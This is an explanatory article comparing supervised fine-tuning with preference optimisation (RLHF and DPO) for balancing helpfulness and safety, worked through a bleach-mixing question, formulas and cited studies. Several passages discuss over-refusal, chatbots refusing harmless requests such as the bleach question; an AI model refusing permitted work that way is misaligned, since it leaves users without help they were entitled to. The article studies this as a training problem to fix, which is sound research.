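# Preference Optimisation and Supervised Fine-Tuning for Balancing Competing Goals in Language Model Outputs

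## What are the competing goals, and what are the two ways of training?

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation are two methods for adjusting a large language model after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of answering questions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning they give the model example responses to imitate, and in preference optimisation they give it comparisons between responses. Developers usually want the model to meet several goals at once, such as helping the user and protecting everybody else, and these goals can conflict. The evidence is mixed on how well examples alone can teach a model to balance them, and on what comparisons add.

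### A question about bleach

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happens when you mix bleach with the other cleaners under the sink. The chemistry is public knowledge. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* lists the main reactions: bleach reacts with ammonia to produce chloramine gases, and with acids such as vinegar to produce chlorine. Both can injure the lungs, and chlorine at very high levels can kill.

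The chatbot could give a bare answer that only names the products that react and the gases they produce. It could refuse in one sentence to discuss hazardous chemicals. Or it could give a careful answer that opens by advising against mixing bleach with other cleaners, explains which products react, describes the symptoms of exposure, and directs anyone who has them to a doctor or the emergency services.

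The bare answer is helpful only in that it gives the user the facts requested. It is poor on safety, because a user about to mix the products may learn the name of the gas without learning to keep away from it. The refusal adds no hazard of its own, but it gives no help, and the user may go ahead and mix the products. It also probably rests on a wrong guess about the user's intent. The California Department of Public Health warned in its *May 2023 Occupational Health Watch* that cleaning "hacks" on social media may be leading people to mix products, so it is easy to imagine an innocent reason for asking. Researchers call this mistake over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The careful answer does well on both helpfulness and safety.

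*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, grades safety by whether the text of a response breaks a content policy. A one-sentence refusal is perfectly safe by that test, whatever the user does next. The training scheme addresses this with a helpfulness score, which counts both direct help, which carries out the user's task, and indirect help, such as a reasoned refusal with constructive alternatives. The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, each between 0 and 1. It is therefore zero for a severe violation, however useful, and low for a curt refusal, which gives little help.

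### Goals that conflict and goals that merely differ

In the bleach example, helpfulness and safety are different goals but hardly conflict, because one response serves both. They do conflict if the user asks how to fill a closed room with the gas. Every detail that makes the response more directly useful then also makes it more dangerous, however it is worded. The chatbot can still help indirectly, but someone has to decide that safety takes priority.

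The same task can therefore move from one situation to the other as the user's intent changes. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one underlying task, and grades helpfulness and harm separately. Hazardous substances were among the areas where models least often stayed safe on all three versions, although their answers to the ambiguous version were still comparatively useful. Current models can say something useful about dangerous chemicals, but they have more trouble adjusting how much they say.

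For training, it helps to define conflict on pairs of responses. Two goals conflict on a pair if they prefer different responses, and the conflict rate is the share of pairs on which this happens. The rate depends on which responses are in the pool. Helpfulness prefers the bare answer to the refusal and safety prefers the refusal, so that pair is in conflict even though a better response to the same prompt exists. A high conflict rate may mean that the goals are incompatible, or only that nobody has put the careful answer into the data. (Incompatibility in the strict sense concerns the Pareto front, the set of results in which no goal can improve unless another gets worse.)

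Real datasets contain both kinds of pair. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes its data on human values as a mixture of complementary and conflicting samples. Studying the conflict by itself required extracting a subset of 7,500 pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other more honest.

Safety against helpfulness has attracted the most study, but the same structure turns up elsewhere:

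- Privacy and usefulness: an editor who removes every name, date and place from a medical letter protects the patient and may leave a letter that no doctor can use.
- Brevity and completeness: each caveat that makes an answer more complete also makes it longer.
- Fluency and constraint-following: a paragraph of exactly fifty words that avoids a certain letter can satisfy its constraints and read badly.

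Pairs of goals can behave differently, so a result for one pair is weak evidence about another. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a single model to follow any weighting of two goals specified in the prompt. Training mostly on fairly even weightings was enough to cover the range between harmlessness and helpfulness. The same approach failed for humour and helpfulness, where the model needed more training on weightings near the extremes.

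### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of given example responses. Each example, or demonstration, consists of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ from a human expert or a strong model. Training adjusts the model so as to reduce a quantity called the loss, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write in this form:

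$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the demonstrations. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

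$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $y_{<j}$ means the tokens before position $j$. Training on the careful answer about bleach raises the probability of each of its tokens, given the question and the words that come before. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this is the pretraining loss with different data and one practical change: developers mask out the prompt, so that the model learns to write answers and does not spend effort on predicting users' questions.

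The formula does not include safety, helpfulness, the refusal or the bare answer. The refusal and the bare answer lose probability only because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one. Zeng and colleagues show that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's distribution of responses and the model's. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when the two are identical. The ideal result of SFT is therefore a model that copies the demonstrator, including whatever balance the demonstrator struck between safety and helpfulness.

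### Preference pairs, reward models and reinforcement learning

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the target of SFT as a curated answer and the target of preference optimisation as a ranking of candidates.

A labeller can easily form two pairs from the three bleach responses, with the careful answer chosen over the refusal in one and over the bare answer in the other. Comparing the bare answer with the refusal is harder, because the labeller must decide which goal matters more. The label records which response the labeller chose, but not why. Developers can also deliberately build a balance into the pairs. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) rewrote doctors' replies in a more soothing way to train its medical system,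 then marked the rewritten version as chosen and the original as rejected.

To learn from such labels, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that labellers usually, though not always, pick the response with the higher score. With $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), the probability of the observed choice is

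$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both does not change it.

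A reward model estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model and add a layer that outputs a single number, then train it on the pairs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. One number per response has to carry all the goals at once, and that has a cost. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both together, and the combined models frequently did worse than those with a single goal. Some of the trouble in balancing goals can therefore arise before anybody has trained the chatbot itself.

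Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the average reward. The second subtracts a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the language model's outputs close to such text. Without the penalty, the language model may also settle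 on a few high-scoring answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs an extra model and a loop in which the language model keeps writing new text during training. Rafailov and colleagues removed both. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on a fixed set of preference pairs with a loss that they derived from the RLHF objective by rewriting the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. It is easiest to read in two steps. The first measures how far training has shifted the probability of a response $y$:

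$$s_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second compares the shifts of the two responses in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The fraction is the probability of a response under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. Its logarithm, the shift, is zero if training has not changed that probability, positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The chosen response's shift minus the rejected response's shift measures how far training has favoured the chosen response. As before, the Bradley–Terry model uses $\sigma$ to convert this difference, multiplied by $\beta$, into a probability that the chosen response wins. The loss is small when that probability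 is close to one.

A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to the reference, as an example shows. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the gap is zero and the loss for a pair is about 0.69. Suppose that training has since made the careful answer about 55 times as likely as before and the refusal about 400 times less likely. The logarithms of these changes are roughly 4 and −6, so the gap is 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability inside the loss is 73 per cent and the loss is still 0.31, so moving further from the reference can still reduce it substantially. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability is above 99 per cent and the loss is below 0.01, which leaves little to gain from moving further.

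Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting and found that the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the chosen response still need not end up more probable than before. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall during training, with the rejected response's falling further.

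DPO rarely starts from a raw pretrained model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference when one is available. Otherwise, they first train a model on the chosen responses, which is also SFT. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes running SFT before preference optimisation as common practice, for stable training and better overall performance. So a paper that reports "SFT versus DPO" is often comparing SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) is unusual in also including DPO alone.

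### What a fair comparison has to separate

If the model trained in both stages does better, the reason could be the data used for each method, the loss, or whether the data already contained the desired balance.

The amount of data is the easiest of these to overlook. In the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, Lambert counts about a million demonstrations for SFT and then about a million preference pairs. A model trained on both has seen far more data than one that stopped after SFT, and it might have improved with any sensible loss. A closer comparison runs SFT on the chosen responses from the same pairs. DPO still trains on the rejected responses as well, but the method is designed to use them.

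When the data are matched, we can learn something about the loss from any remaining difference, provided that "DPO" refers to the same loss in each study. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* gives a formula for DPO without a reference model, so its results concern a somewhat different method from the one that Rafailov and colleagues proposed.

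Neither loss can produce a balance that is missing from the data. If experts answered every question about chemicals with a refusal, SFT would teach the model to refuse, and so would DPO on pairs in which the refusal always wins. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this effect can be in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. Their SFT model gave harmless responses 46.7 per cent of the time. They measured helpfulness by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's, and set the SFT model's win rate at 50 per cent. With the same loss in both runs, DPO on safety pairs raised harmlessness to 90.4 per cent and cut the win rate to 35.9 per cent, while DPO on helpfulness pairs cut harmlessness to 30.0 per cent and raised the win rate to 68.3 per cent.

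They also built pairs that reflected both goals, choosing the highest-scoring safe response and rejecting the lowest-scoring unsafe one. Training on safety and helpfulness prompts together, with 16 sampled responses per prompt, produced a model that was 99.5 per cent harmless with a win rate of 54.4. This model beat the SFT model on both goals but was much less helpful than the one trained on the helpfulness pairs alone. The model generated the responses in these pairs itself, so the labelling rule may not explain all of the improvement.

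## Why do imitation and preference training settle a conflict between goals differently?

SFT and DPO would usually produce different models even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, because different distributions of responses minimise their losses. When goals conflict, the SFT model reproduces the mixture of answers in its demonstrations. The DPO model starts from what the reference model writes and shifts probability towards responses that labellers prefer, so it can favour a compromise that hardly any demonstrator wrote.

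### What supervised fine-tuning converges to

SFT ideally copies its demonstrator, and if several demonstrators disagree, it copies the group. Suppose that a share $w_i$ of the demonstrations for a prompt comes from demonstrator $i$, who writes response $y$ with probability $p_i(y \mid x)$. The SFT loss is lowest at

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y \mid x)$$

This is an arithmetic mixture, a weighted average of probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that sampling from such a mixture is the same as picking one member of the group at random and then sampling from that member's distribution. If half of the experts give the bare answer about bleach and the other half refuse, the ideal SFT model does each half the time and never gives the careful answer, because no expert wrote it.

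Rafailov and colleagues give a similar example to explain why imitation is not enough. A model should know about a misconception that 50 per cent of people hold, but it should not state it as fact in 50 per cent of its answers on the subject.

SFT also penalises a model for leaving out a less common kind of response. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound on the divergence between the demonstrations and the model. If a kind of response makes up even a tiny share of the demonstrations, the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero. For example, if one demonstration in a hundred were a refusal, a model that gave refusals zero probability would have an infinite loss.

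Real models rarely choose between the two styles with equal probability. Most prompts appear in the data only once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and it may pick up cues that separate the experts' answers, such as an angry tone in the question. It may also blend the two styles in ways that the ideal solution does not. Developers can make the output more predictable by always taking the most probable response, but this selects the more common style rather than a compromise between the two.

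### The optimum of reward maximisation

RLHF has a different optimum, which takes a few lines of algebra to find. For a single prompt, and leaving out $x$ for brevity, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

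The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, fixes that and gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term does not depend on the model being trained, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to treat RLHF as matching a target distribution.

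Each response's target probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Small differences in reward can have large effects. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's probability by about 2.7 relative to the others, and an extra 0.3 multiplies it by about 20.

Nobody can compute $Z$ directly for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this. Solving the formula for the reward gives

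$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z$ cancels:

$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The DPO loss comes from putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model being trained. If labellers' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons cover all the responses, the loss is lowest at $\pi^*$, which RLHF would also reach. This guarantee is weaker when the pairs are few or come from a different language model.

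### Three responses to the bleach question

An example with invented scores shows how much the two optima can differ. Response A, the bare answer, scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Response B, the refusal, scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Response C, the careful answer, scores 0.8 on both. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each, and C a probability of 0.10.

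If the two goals have equal weight, A and B each have a combined reward of 0.5 and C has 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 0.3 multiplies C's probability by about 20 relative to A and B, raising it from 0.10 to 0.69. The table compares this with several other ways of training or combining models. Some rows do not sum to one because of rounding.

| Model | A (bare answer) | B (refusal) | C (careful answer) |
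|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SFT on demonstrations split evenly between A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reward for helpfulness only | 0.97 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Reward for safety only | under 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Reward with equal weights | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Average of the two single-goal models | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Product of the two single-goal models | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

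Training on either goal alone makes the careful answer less likely than it was in the reference model. But multiplying the probabilities from the two resulting models makes it the most likely response, with the same probability it has after training on both goals together.

### Arithmetic and geometric mixtures

The agreement between the product and the equal-weights model is no accident. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, rely on a general version of it. Let $\pi_i$ be the optimum for goal $i$ alone, so that $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$. Raising each of these models to the power of its objective weight $w_i$ and multiplying them gives

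$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\sum_i w_i}\; e^{\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(y)}$$

When the weights add up to one, the right-hand side is proportional to the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards. This requires the single-goal models to share a reference model and a value of $\beta$. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) contains much the same derivation.

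The product is a geometric mixture, which is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. SFT on demonstrations pooled from the two single-goal models would give the arithmetic mixture. In the example, A has a probability of 0.97 under the helpful model and about 0.00004 under the safe one, so its arithmetic mean is 0.49 but its geometric mean is below 0.007. C has a probability of 0.03 under both models, so both of its means are 0.03. C is therefore much less likely than A in the arithmetic mixture but is the most likely response in the geometric mixture.

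Statisticians faced the same choice when combining experts' forecasts, and they call the two methods linear and logarithmic pooling. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one expert puts the chance of an event at 0.001 and another at 0.5. Linear pooling, which is a plain average, gives about 0.25, while logarithmic pooling gives about 0.03. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as a reason to use the logarithmic pool, because it gives more influence to an expert's low probability. In the extreme case, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* points out that any expert with a non-zero weight can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, since the logarithmic pool then gives it zero too.

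The reference model can also veto a response. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) treats the RLHF optimum as a logarithmic pool of the reference model and a distribution implied by the reward. A response that the reference model can never produce keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

Shi and colleagues used the product formula to generate text, a method they call multi-objective decoding. At each step, it applies the formula to the single-goal models' probabilities for the next token and picks the token with the highest result. They tested it with Llama-2-7B models that they had trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With equal weight on all three goals, the method achieved 12.8 per cent more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters, another way to combine them that takes little compute.

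In theory, the method should also match a model trained directly on the weighted reward. It did worse than such a model when balancing harmlessness and humour, but generally did better on summaries of Reddit posts. The formula is therefore a good but inexact guide to practice. Trained models only approximate their ideal optima, and Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting loss shrinks in proportion to the error in the single-goal models. They also warn that the theory concerns whole responses, while the method works one token at a time. It may not be possible to tell from the first few words of an answer whether it will be careful.

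Another of their experiments shows that a product of models can fail to balance the goals. They combined a coding model trained by SFT with two larger models trained by DPO, one of them for safety. With weights of 0.75 on the coding model and 0.10 and 0.15 on the others, the coding score rose from 41.7 to 45.1, and the rate of toxic output fell from 5 per cent to about 0.6. With nearly equal weights, toxicity almost disappeared, but the coding score dropped to 22.0, below that of any of the three models alone. A geometric mixture favours responses to which no model gives a very low probability, and for some tasks those responses are not good.

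### When the balanced response is rare

Now suppose that the reference model gives the careful answer, C, a probability of only 0.001, with the rest split evenly between A and B. The reward still multiplies C's probability by about 20 relative to the others, but that raises it only to 0.02. The model almost always gives the bare answer or refuses, even though C has by far the highest reward.

A smaller $\beta$ makes C more likely but also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. At $\beta = 0.03$, the factor is about 22,000 and C's probability reaches 0.96, but a response that the reward model overrates by 0.1 becomes 28 times as likely relative to the others, compared with 2.7 times at $\beta = 0.1$. Labellers would also have trouble discovering that C is better if developers sample pairs from the reference model, because only about two pairs in a thousand would contain C. Nearly all the rest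 would compare A and B or repeat the same response, which provides no information about C.

A smaller $\beta$ helps only if the balanced response has a higher combined reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that when two responses have the same reward, the optimum keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the original example, if C scored 0.5 on both goals, its combined reward would equal that of A and B, and its probability would stay at 0.10. If it scored 0.4 on both, its probability would fall to 0.04.

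That may not be what the developers want. Many people would choose a mediocre but acceptable answer over one that fails completely on safety, and a weighted sum cannot represent that preference. The reward OpenAI used for safe completions can, because it multiplies helpfulness by safety. Under that reward, A and B would both score zero, and even the version of C with 0.4 on both goals would rise from 0.10 to about 0.35. So the compromise preference training reaches depends on how the labels or the reward combine the goals.

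SFT on demonstrations of C avoids all of this. Its optimum gives C with a probability of one, even if the reference model almost never wrote it. Imitation can balance goals well if somebody supplies demonstrations that already do so. Preference training is more useful when people can recognise a good balance but seldom write it themselves, and when the model already produces it often enough for labellers to see it. The two methods therefore suit different projects. A company may be able to pay experts to write careful answers to a few hundred questions about chemicals, but not to every borderline question its users might ask.

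### Two losses on the same pairs

Matched comparisons usually run SFT on the chosen responses rather than on expert demonstrations of C. The example shows why SFT may gain little from chosen responses.

Suppose developers draw pairs from the original reference model, which gives C a probability of 0.10, and labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the combined rewards. A reward gap of 0.3 means C beats A or B about 57 per cent of the time. With unlimited pairs and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO recovers the gap from these labels and raises C's probability to 0.69. SFT on the chosen responses raises it only to 0.11. In 81 per cent of pairs neither response is C, but SFT still trains on the chosen one. Even if labellers picked C every time they saw it, SFT would raise its probability only to 0.19.

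*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in experiments comparing many training methods, on problems ranging from small artificial ones to standard preference datasets. Supervised methods, including SFT on preferred responses, could not effectively move probability from low-reward to high-reward responses. Methods that explicitly lower the probability of worse responses, or that sample fresh responses during training, did better. The difference mattered most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. Supervised training could work well on its own when those responses were already likely.

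A rejected response helps only if its label adds information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for a method that builds preference pairs from demonstrations without anyone judging the responses. The demonstration is the chosen response, and a fresh sample from the model is the rejected one. For a linear version of the loss, the average update is exactly the same as in SFT. The model produces the rejected samples in proportion to its own probabilities, so lowering the probability of them all has no net effect on average.

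Mixing labels from people with different goals also differs from adding up their rewards. Suppose half of the labellers judge only helpfulness and half judge only safety. With the scores in the example, DPO trained on their pooled labels would give C a probability of 0.65, close to the 0.69 from equal weights. If the scores ran from 0 to 10 and $\beta$ were 1, the equal-weights optimum would still be 0.69, but the pooled labels would raise C only to 0.12. Each group would be nearly unanimous, so the labels would no longer show that safety labellers prefer C to A by far more than helpfulness labellers prefer A to C.

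Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that the gap between imitation and preference training is smaller than it looks. They choose a reward $r$ so that a distribution of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r}$ imitates the chosen responses, using the same kind of loss as SFT. That loss involves a sum over all the responses the reference model might give, which they replace with a sum over the two responses in the preference pair, each weighted by half. This gives exactly the Bradley–Terry loss for training a reward model. The reinforcement learning stage then trains the language model to match the distribution that the reward defines.

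Under this account, SFT on the chosen responses and RLHF with $\beta = 1$ have the same optimum in theory. In the example, RLHF with $\beta = 1$ gives C a probability of 0.13 and SFT gives it 0.11. The difference comes from replacing the full sum with a single pair. At $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF gives C a probability of 0.69, so it no longer resembles imitation. Xiao and colleagues also derive DPO as a form of imitation, but that derivation assumes that the rejected responses are ordinary samples from the reference model. In real preference data, the rejected responses are the ones that lost a comparison, so they are a biased sample.

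Their own experiments suggest that preference training goes beyond copying. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on summaries and dialogues, and asked GPT-4 to compare its outputs with the chosen responses in the data. A perfect imitator of the chosen responses should win about half of these comparisons. The model trained with DPO won 57.6 per cent on summaries and 59.4 per cent on dialogues. With their new method, direct imitation learning, it won 60.3 and 65.0 per cent. Despite its name, that method also trains on rejected responses, by lowering their probability relative to the reference model.

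DPO improved some results but made others worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score fell from 28.1 after SFT to 21.8 after DPO, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's fell from 46.3 to 38.7. Xiao and colleagues' method, direct imitation learning, raised the SFT scores to 32.2 and 49.0. They attribute part of the difference to DPO lowering the probability of the chosen responses much more than their method does.

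### An early comparison at Anthropic

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two kinds of training in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), well before DPO existed. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used pairs of texts, one good and one bad. An imitation model trained on only the good text, while a preference model learned to score the good text higher than the bad one. The researchers then ranked new texts with both models, using the average log probability per token as the imitation model's score.

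The preference models did much better than the imitation models on the three tasks that the researchers classed as ranked, where quality comes in many degrees: choosing the better of two summaries, the most sensible continuation of an event, and the more pleasant of two scenarios. Their lead also tended to grow with model size. There was little difference on the six binary tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong. These included judging whether a Python function passes its tests and whether an action is morally acceptable.

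Askell and colleagues explain that an imitation model must either train on only the very best examples, which leaves it with little data, or copy many examples of lower quality. A preference model can learn from a comparison between two mediocre texts without copying either. SFT has the same difficulty as the imitation model with pairs that do not contain C.

Balancing helpfulness against safety looks more like a ranked task, since there are many grades between a reckless answer and a useless refusal. Checking whether a response breaks one specific rule is closer to a binary task. The distinction is loose, though. Askell and colleagues note that code either passes its tests or fails them, but its quality is a matter of degree. Their imitation models also started unusually strong on the coding task because they had already trained on a lot of Python. Above all, the experiment measured how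 well models rank texts. It supports learning a reward model from comparisons, but a model that ranks answers well does not necessarily write better ones.

### Does the direction of the KL divergence explain the difference?

Many papers explain the advantage of preference training in another way, through the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence between a target distribution $p$ and a model $\pi$ is not symmetrical:

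$$\text{forward: } D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad \text{reverse: } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

SFT minimises forward KL with the demonstrations as the target, which penalises the model for missing any response that the demonstrations contain. The RLHF objective contains reverse KL with $\pi^*$ as the target, which penalises the model for giving responses that $\pi^*$ rarely gives. In the standard terms, which Lambert uses, forward KL is mode covering because it spreads probability over every common type of response (a mode), and reverse KL is mode seeking because it can settle on one type and ignore the others.

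The contrast is easiest to see in a model that is too limited to match its target, such as one that writes two sentences but cannot see the first while writing the second. Suppose half of the target responses are the bare answer and half are the refusal, each two sentences long. Under forward KL, the model does best by choosing each sentence at random from the two responses, so half of its outputs begin as one response and end as the other. Under reverse KL, it does best by always giving the bare answer or always refusing, which keeps its outputs coherent. Neither direction produces the careful answer.

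Tajwar and colleagues apply the idea to training speed. They argue that mode-seeking methods quickly move probability onto a few high-reward responses, whereas supervised methods push up the probability of all high-reward responses at once. Xiao and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why SFT does worse than RLHF in practice, even though they derive the same optimum for both.

This is at best an incomplete explanation of how SFT and DPO settle conflicts. If the target is the same and the model can represent it, both divergences reach zero at the same point. In the bleach example, SFT on responses sampled from the equal-weights optimum would give C a probability of 0.69, just as reinforcement learning would. SFT on A and B gives C a probability of zero because its target is different. GX-Chen and colleagues similarly argue that in reinforcement learning, the reward, the reference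 model, and the type and strength of the penalty together define the target, which may itself concentrate on a single type of response. A lack of variety can then be the correct solution to the problem the developers set, whichever direction of KL they use as the penalty.

Researchers disagree about which direction of KL divergence DPO minimises. Ji and colleagues argue that it minimises the forward KL from $\pi^*$ to the model, which would be the same direction as SFT. Xiao and colleagues derive it from a reverse KL to the distribution of chosen responses. Swamy and colleagues describe it as a forward KL over the labels on pairs, not over responses. These descriptions rest on different assumptions about the data, so each can hold in its own setting. But because they differ on the direction, it is hard to attribute DPO's advantage over SFT to reverse KL.

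The direction of the KL divergence can still matter in practice. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that forward and reverse KL share an optimum only if the model has enough capacity and training finds the global optimum, and that these conditions rarely hold when a small model learns from a large one. Reverse KL often does better in that setting, though it can stay low even when the small model poorly matches the large model's probabilities for less likely tokens.

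Other results favour forward KL. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to learn from a teacher, changing only the direction of the divergence. On news facts that the model did not know beforehand, it reached 38 per cent accuracy with forward KL and 11 per cent with reverse KL. On a tool-use task, it started at 34 per cent and reached 66 per cent with forward KL and 56 per cent with reverse KL. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to reverse KL, because the other settings came from the main experiments, which used forward KL. The pattern still makes sense, because reverse KL weights each possible output by the model's own probability. An output that the model hardly ever produces therefore contributes little to training, and this includes the careful answer when its probability starts at 0.001.

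Mode-seeking reinforcement learning can preserve more of a model's earlier knowledge than mode-covering SFT does, although, as Lambert points out, one might expect the reverse. This can happen because reinforcement learning can shift a type of response that the model already gives towards the target and leave the rest unchanged, while SFT moves probability away from old behaviour to cover the new examples.

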